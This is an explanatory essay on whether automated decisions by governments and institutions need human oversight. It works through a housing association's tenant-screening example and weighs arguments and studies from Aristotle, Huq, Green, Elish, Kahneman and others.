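The oldest argument comes from Aristotle, who observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that lawmakers have to write general rules, although some cases won't fit them. In such cases, a good judge corrects the rule by deciding as the lawmaker would have if he had known of the case. Aristotle called this correction equity, and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

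Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, has applied a similar idea to algorithms. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Justice requires an institution to decide each case on its own merits.
2. A statistical system decides a case by its resemblance to earlier ones.
3. Resemblance to earlier cases can't show that this case is an exception to the pattern.
4. Individual justice therefore needs human judgement.

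One objection is that people generalise too. A caseworker who excuses Marta's debt because she was in hospital relies on a belief about what usually happens to people in hospital. Huq adds that governments rely on evidence about whole populations when they require seat belts or vaccinations, and few people think this wrongs the individual. The association could also give the software Marta's discharge letter, so that it could take her hospital stay into account.

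A defender can reply that the problem is the closed list of relevant facts rather than generalisation itself. A caseworker can consider a reason that nobody listed and ask what the rule is for. The association looks at old debts because they suggest future ones, but a debt that arose from an accident and was paid by an insurer is very weak evidence of future debt. A language model can now generate that argument too, so the defender has to rely on the caseworker's recognised authority to choose between a rule and its purpose when they conflict. This supports a weaker conclusion than Binns's, because the board could conceivably take responsibility for exceptions that it authorises software to make.

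The argument is more convincing for accusations than for forecasts, as Huq partly accepts. In his example, his laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. While he is out of the room, he believes the screen is blue, and a friend walking past sees that it is. His belief may be quite reasonable, but unlike hers, it doesn't depend on the screen's actual colour. A landlord can forecast late payment from group statistics. But if it accused Marta of inventing her accident because most applicants with such stories invent them, it would make the same accusation even if she were telling the truth. Punishing people on such evidence doesn't deter lying, because honest applicants fare no better than liars.

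Individual justice also conflicts with equal treatment. If one caseworker excuses a debt and her colleague refuses to excuse a similar one, the second applicant has a grievance that a rigid rule would have avoided. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes this as a permanent dilemma for frontline officials, who are supposed to treat everyone alike and respond to each person's circumstances.

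### Contestability

Marta's knowledge of her accident can correct the decision only if someone hears it, takes it seriously and has the power to change the result. This argument requires only that applicants sometimes know things that aren't in the file, not that people forecast better than software.

The American legal scholar Danielle Citron made an influential version of this argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits software, and claimants could hardly challenge a rule they had never seen. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to any testing before an agency adopts a system. They point out that a legislature can fix the steps of an appeal in detail or leave them open, and that it can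 regulate only the procedure or also specify when the person should win.

Huq begins with a case much like Marta's. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq doesn't deny that she suffered an injustice, but he objects that other people, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, will appeal against correct refusals. An official can't easily tell which stories are true, and wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than having been wronged. In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, a Psyche essay for general readers, Huq gives the example of wealthy parents who object to low grades that their children deserved.

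Suppose 60 refused applicants appeal to the housing association. By its own rules it should have accepted 15 of them and was right to refuse the other 45. If the panel accepts 80% of the good appeals and 40% of the bad ones, it corrects 12 errors and makes 18 new ones.

This is a serious objection to careless appeals, but two changes would largely answer it. The panel could verify what people say, for example by ringing the hospital. If it then accepted only 10% of the bad appeals, it would make four or five new errors and still correct 12. The association could also help people to appeal, by telling every refused applicant which fact counted most against them and offering a telephone call. If 45 wrongly refused applicants then appealed instead of 15, the panel would correct 36 errors and make 18, even without more careful checks.

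Huq also argues that where the law lists the relevant facts in advance, as many benefit rules do, new facts can't change the result. This is true of facts outside the list, but the data on the listed facts may be wrong, as the fortnightly earnings figures used in the Robodebt scheme often were.

It is less clear that the listener has to be human. If a machine could weigh Marta's reasons, check her letter and change the result, she would have much of what contestability is meant to provide. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that research on oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system, but thinks it matters at least as much whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. If a landlord's caseworker decides from the file without speaking to Marta, the landlord could satisfy the right to a human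 decision and still fail this test.

### Role reversal

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) expect machines to become more accurate than human judges, but don't think this would settle whether machines should judge. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, they argue that in a democracy those who judge should also be open to judgement. Jurors judge a defendant knowing that they could one day be on trial themselves, which makes the verdict a decision among equals. A machine can't be put on trial, so they think courts won't be ready for robot judges until there are robot defendants.

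In practice, the roles are seldom so easy to reverse. A salaried caseworker is unlikely to need one of the association's flats, and few judges have spent a night in jail because they couldn't pay bail. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that what matters is the judge's legal position, since the same law applies to her. But the people who design and approve a system are subject to it too, so a critic may ask why their involvement isn't enough. The best answer is probably that they never have to look at a particular defendant and decide to send him to prison.

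A right to a human decision could also lead to more errors. If juries wrongly convicted 5 of every 100 innocent defendants and a machine convicted only 2, keeping the jury would send three more innocent people to prison for every 100 tried, and those three might reasonably have preferred the machine. Huq also doubts that a human decision always respects people more. A claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry and may dislike her, and an impersonal machine would spare her this. He suspects that the wish for a human being may fade as people get used to machines, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* makes a similar prediction about public opinion.

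Role reversal seems to deserve some weight when a decision expresses the community's blame, as a criminal verdict does. It is much harder to see why an applicant for a loan or a flat should accept more errors for the sake of role reversal.

### Accountability and the moral crumple zone

If the refusal leaves Marta homeless, someone should have to explain it and bear the consequences. Unlike software, a named official can feel ashamed, lose her job and make amends, and knowing this may make her more careful.

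When an automated system fails, a person who had little control over it can end up taking the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man because of a false match by facial recognition software. The three companies that had produced the system blamed the officers who used it. So did the police chief, who called their work "sloppy" and said that the software had not failed. Yet he had acknowledged that it was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but they hadn't chosen the software.

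The natural remedy is to match responsibility to power. Caseworkers can fairly answer for a decision if they have enough time, evidence and authority to make it, but should answer for very little if they get one minute for each file. The board should answer for the software, the staffing and the choice of what to predict. But if it can answer for the whole system, accountability no longer requires a person in every decision, just as a carmaker can answer for faulty brakes without testing each car.

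This does not explain the decision in an individual case. If the association's error rate is 5% and the board expected 5%, the board can truthfully say that the system is working as planned. Marta would still want to know why she was refused, and nobody on the board has looked at her case.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq writes about governments that hand out benefits or use force against individuals, and about high-volume decisions where past data allow useful predictions. He considers four kinds of justification for a right to a human decision: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part, the way a state ought to act, and effects on society as a whole. He concludes that none of them supports the right in general.

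He argues that machines often make fewer errors than the people they would replace. The American constitution guarantees a process with an acceptable rate of error, not a correct decision for everyone, so Catherine Taylor's case alone doesn't prove that the system was unlawful or even unjust. The relevant comparison is between all the errors each system makes.

Huq also does not think a state must have a person give reasons for each decision. Governments do many things without stating reasons, and an algorithm's designers supply reasons in advance when they choose its purpose and data. Those reasons are harder to alter later than the ones an official thinks of after deciding. He grants that human involvement can benefit society as a whole by slowing a government down. If someone had to approve every drone strike, for instance, there might be fewer of them. But he thinks rules aimed directly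 at such dangers would work better than a right that individuals may or may not use.

He also worries that correcting mistakes one at a time can delay fixing the system that produces them. If hospital stays matter and the form has no box for them, the association should add one, which would help every later applicant in Marta's position. Scarce staff time may therefore do more good if it is spent testing the system rather than hearing appeals.

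Huq proposes a right to a *well-calibrated* machine decision instead of a human one. Such a decision would also take account of due process, privacy and equality. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if the event happens as often as the score implies, so about 30% of the applicants given a 30% risk of falling behind with the rent would do so.

Calibration alone would be a poor guarantee. If 10% of all tenants fall behind, a system that gives everyone a risk of 10% is perfectly calibrated and completely useless. It can't ensure equality either. Imagine two groups of 1,000 applicants, in which 20% and 40% would fall behind. In both groups, the system flags 60% of those who would fall behind, and 60% of its flags are correct:

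| | Group with 20% risk | Group with 40% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Would fall behind | 200 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 120 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Share of reliable tenants wrongly flagged | 80 of 800, or 10% | 160 of 600, or 27% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, but a reliable tenant in the higher-risk group is more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged. Huq notes that the common measures of false positives can't all be equal across groups at once, and that human decisions have the same problem. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality the right should protect, which isn't a technical question.

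Solove and Matsumi (2024) dispute the claim that people's flaws justify automation. They argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision, and that algorithms aren't ready to handle the emotional and moral side of decisions and may never be. The first point describes the proxy-target problem well. The second is weaker, since people also sometimes handle emotional and moral matters badly.

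Huq concedes more in his exceptions than his conclusion suggests. He would not allow machine decisions where there is no suitable outcome to predict, or where the decision involves ethical or morally charged judgement. Both exceptions plausibly cover the association's duty to allocate its flats fairly. Huq also prefers testing systems to hearing individuals, but an auditor who reads Marta's file will find nothing wrong with it. The association may never learn that its form needs a box for hospital stays unless it listens to people like her. Huq accepts that individual reviews can help reveal faults in the system, which seems a good reason to keep them.

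### Noise in human judgement

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein give another argument against relying on people. They distinguish *bias*, an error that leans in one direction, from *noise*, the variation between judgements that should be identical. At an insurance company they studied, two underwriters who priced the same risk typically differed by 55%. The company's executives had expected about 10%.

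If we measure error by its average square, the two sources simply add up:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Say that Marta deserves 60 points on the association's scale. The software gives every such applicant 54, so it has a bias of 6, no noise and a mean squared error of 36. Caseworkers give 60 on average but vary with a standard deviation of 10, which makes their error 100. Although they have no bias at all, they do much worse, and Marta's result depends on who opens her file.

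Human decisions can become less noisy, though. If three caseworkers judge her independently and the association averages their scores, the squared noise falls to a third and the error falls to about 33, slightly lower than the software's. That takes three times as many staff. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend independent judgements and structured procedures as well as algorithms.

Some variation between officials arises because they have different information, and this isn't noise. The underwriters all had the same file, so nothing relevant to the price could explain why they differed. In ordinary work, a caseworker may make a telephone call and, because of what she learns, accept an applicant whom a colleague who didn't call would refuse. Huq notes that sentencing differences between American federal judges grew after the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005,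 and almost doubled in some places. This suggests a great deal of noise, but he concedes that a disparity alone doesn't prove that the system is flawed.

### Experiments on human oversight

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments dated January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations.

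*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites two further results of this meta-analysis. Combining people with AI reduced accuracy in decision tasks but improved results in creative ones. The combination also did worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger, and better than either alone where the person was stronger. Wilson and colleagues infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. That doesn't quite follow, because the study compares the combination with the better of the two, not with its own earlier performance. If the AI improves from 90% to 95% correct and the combination from 85% to 88%, the loss from involving a person grows, but the decisions still get better.

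In-Mind's review *Human oversight of AI* uses an imaginary hospital system to explain the difficulty. The system is right in 90% of cases and the doctors in 80%. If each diagnosis is a yes or no and their errors are independent, the system and a doctor disagree about 26 of every 100 patients, and the system is right about 18 of them. A doctor who overrules the system in a random half of these cases gains 4 correct diagnoses and loses 9, so accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. If she overrules it in 6 of the 8 cases where she is right and only 2 of the 18 where she is wrong, accuracy rises to 94%. She therefore needs some way to tell when to trust herself, and the most promising one is to check whether she knows a fact about the patient that the system doesn't have.

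Reviewers may also correct the wrong things. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova with 292 students at ETH Zurich in autumn 2021. The students used short personal profiles to predict how other people had done in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers chose human advice that was almost identical to the model's. When the students could not change the advice, 66% preferred the model's. Being allowed to adjust it raised this share by 7 percentage points.

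The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate, although the effect wasn't statistically significant for the algorithm's advice. The students were also less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and when they did adjust it, they tended to change it by less. This happened whether the advice came from people or the algorithm. The second result is more worrying because a reviewer is supposed to be most useful when the system is badly wrong. But the students were judging strangers from profiles that gave them little basis for recognising a bad prediction.

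Professionals had similar trouble with discrimination in a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, but their own prejudices still affected their decisions. In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed guidance on when to override the AI. So some may have been doing what they thought their employers wanted.

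A system can also influence people who don't follow its recommendations. According to Green, experiments with judges, law students and members of the public suggest that seeing a risk score makes people give more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without noticing. This is a particular problem for the argument from individual justice, which depends on the reviewer to take those other considerations into account. Explanations don't reliably help, and in some studies they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

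In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a person is involved, partly because they expect to be able to ask that person for an explanation or change their mind. If the reviewer can't explain the decision or reconsider it, people are accepting the system partly because of a safeguard it lacks.

Experiments in which the reviewer sees the same information as the system mainly measure how well people detect errors. They provide much less evidence about a caseworker who phones the applicant for more information. The results are a strong argument against having someone approve thousands of outputs from a screen, but only a weak one against giving an applicant a proper hearing.

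### Loss of reviewers' skill

Even a good reviewer may get worse with time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that people learn to judge a system's work by doing the work themselves, and that they stop doing it once they have the system. A lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI may no longer notice what a contract has left out. As systems improve, they take over more of the work, so the reviewer gets less practice while the remaining errors become harder to find. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much the same problem in industrial control rooms in 1983.

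Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide some field evidence from medicine. They studied examinations done without AI by experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

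The usual remedy is regular practice without the system, just as pilots must practise flying without the autopilot. The housing association could have its caseworkers decide one file in twenty before they see the score. With 10,000 applications a year and half an hour for each file, this would take 250 hours a year. It would also show how accurate the caseworkers are on their own and how often they are right when they disagree with the software. The practice need not harm applicants, because caseworkers can still look at the score before making their decisions final.

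This kind of practice preserves the skill of reading a file. Caseworkers also need to know how to interview an applicant and whom to telephone, and they would lose those skills just as easily if they only confirmed the software's results.

### Green's institutional oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". He concludes that under all three approaches, people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make bad systems look safe.

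This second claim is Green's most distinctive. An agency with a human reviewer can praise the software's precision when it wants to adopt it and call it mere advice when critics object, whereas without a reviewer it would have to defend the algorithm itself. Austria's public employment service has described its algorithm both as objective and precise and as a "second opinion" for its staff. Green finds a similar contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling. The Wisconsin court accepted a risk score partly because the judge would have passed the same sentence without it, but risk scores are useful only if they sometimes change sentences.

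He would have agencies justify a system before they adopt it:

1. The agency considers whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban police facial recognition, for instance, however accurate it became.
2. It assesses how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.
3. If people are to work with the algorithm, researchers test whether they can, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it.
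4. The agency publishes its case, including a plan to monitor how staff use the system.
5. The public or an elected body approves or rejects it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

The assessment in the second step would lead to these arrangements:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
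| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm only if research shows that it helps | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm only if research shows that it helps |

This is a much better practical safeguard than a general instruction to keep someone involved. A test like the one in the third step might have shown, before the launch, that an officer with 72 seconds for each loan can't find the parental leave in a file. One weakness is that Green requires evidence for algorithms but not for the people they would replace. The insurance company's underwriters would probably have failed any such test, and while an agency gathers its evidence, its staff keep deciding applications as they do now. He answers that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform the old system in other ways.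 That is true, but other reforms also take time and may not work.

His proposal answers some of the moral arguments better than others. It meets Elish's warning almost completely, because the leaders who choose a system would have to defend it in public and couldn't so easily blame the officer who used it. It also makes room for individual justice by leaving decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly to people. But researchers need a measure of success to show that the algorithm helps those people. They can count missed payments, while people disagree about which allocations were fair.

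Green offers a collective substitute for role reversal, in which voters and councillors would approve rules that also apply to them. This substitute is weaker when the people who approve a system will rarely be subject to it. Most councillors, for example, are unlikely to join a waiting list for cheap flats.

The proposal does least for contestability. Green criticises appeals because they put the burden on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom lack the time or knowledge to use them. That is a good reason to make appeals easier and to review some refusals without waiting for a complaint, but a council's approval does not replace a hearing. The association could test its software thoroughly, train its caseworkers, publish the results and win a public vote without anyone learning that Marta had been in hospital.
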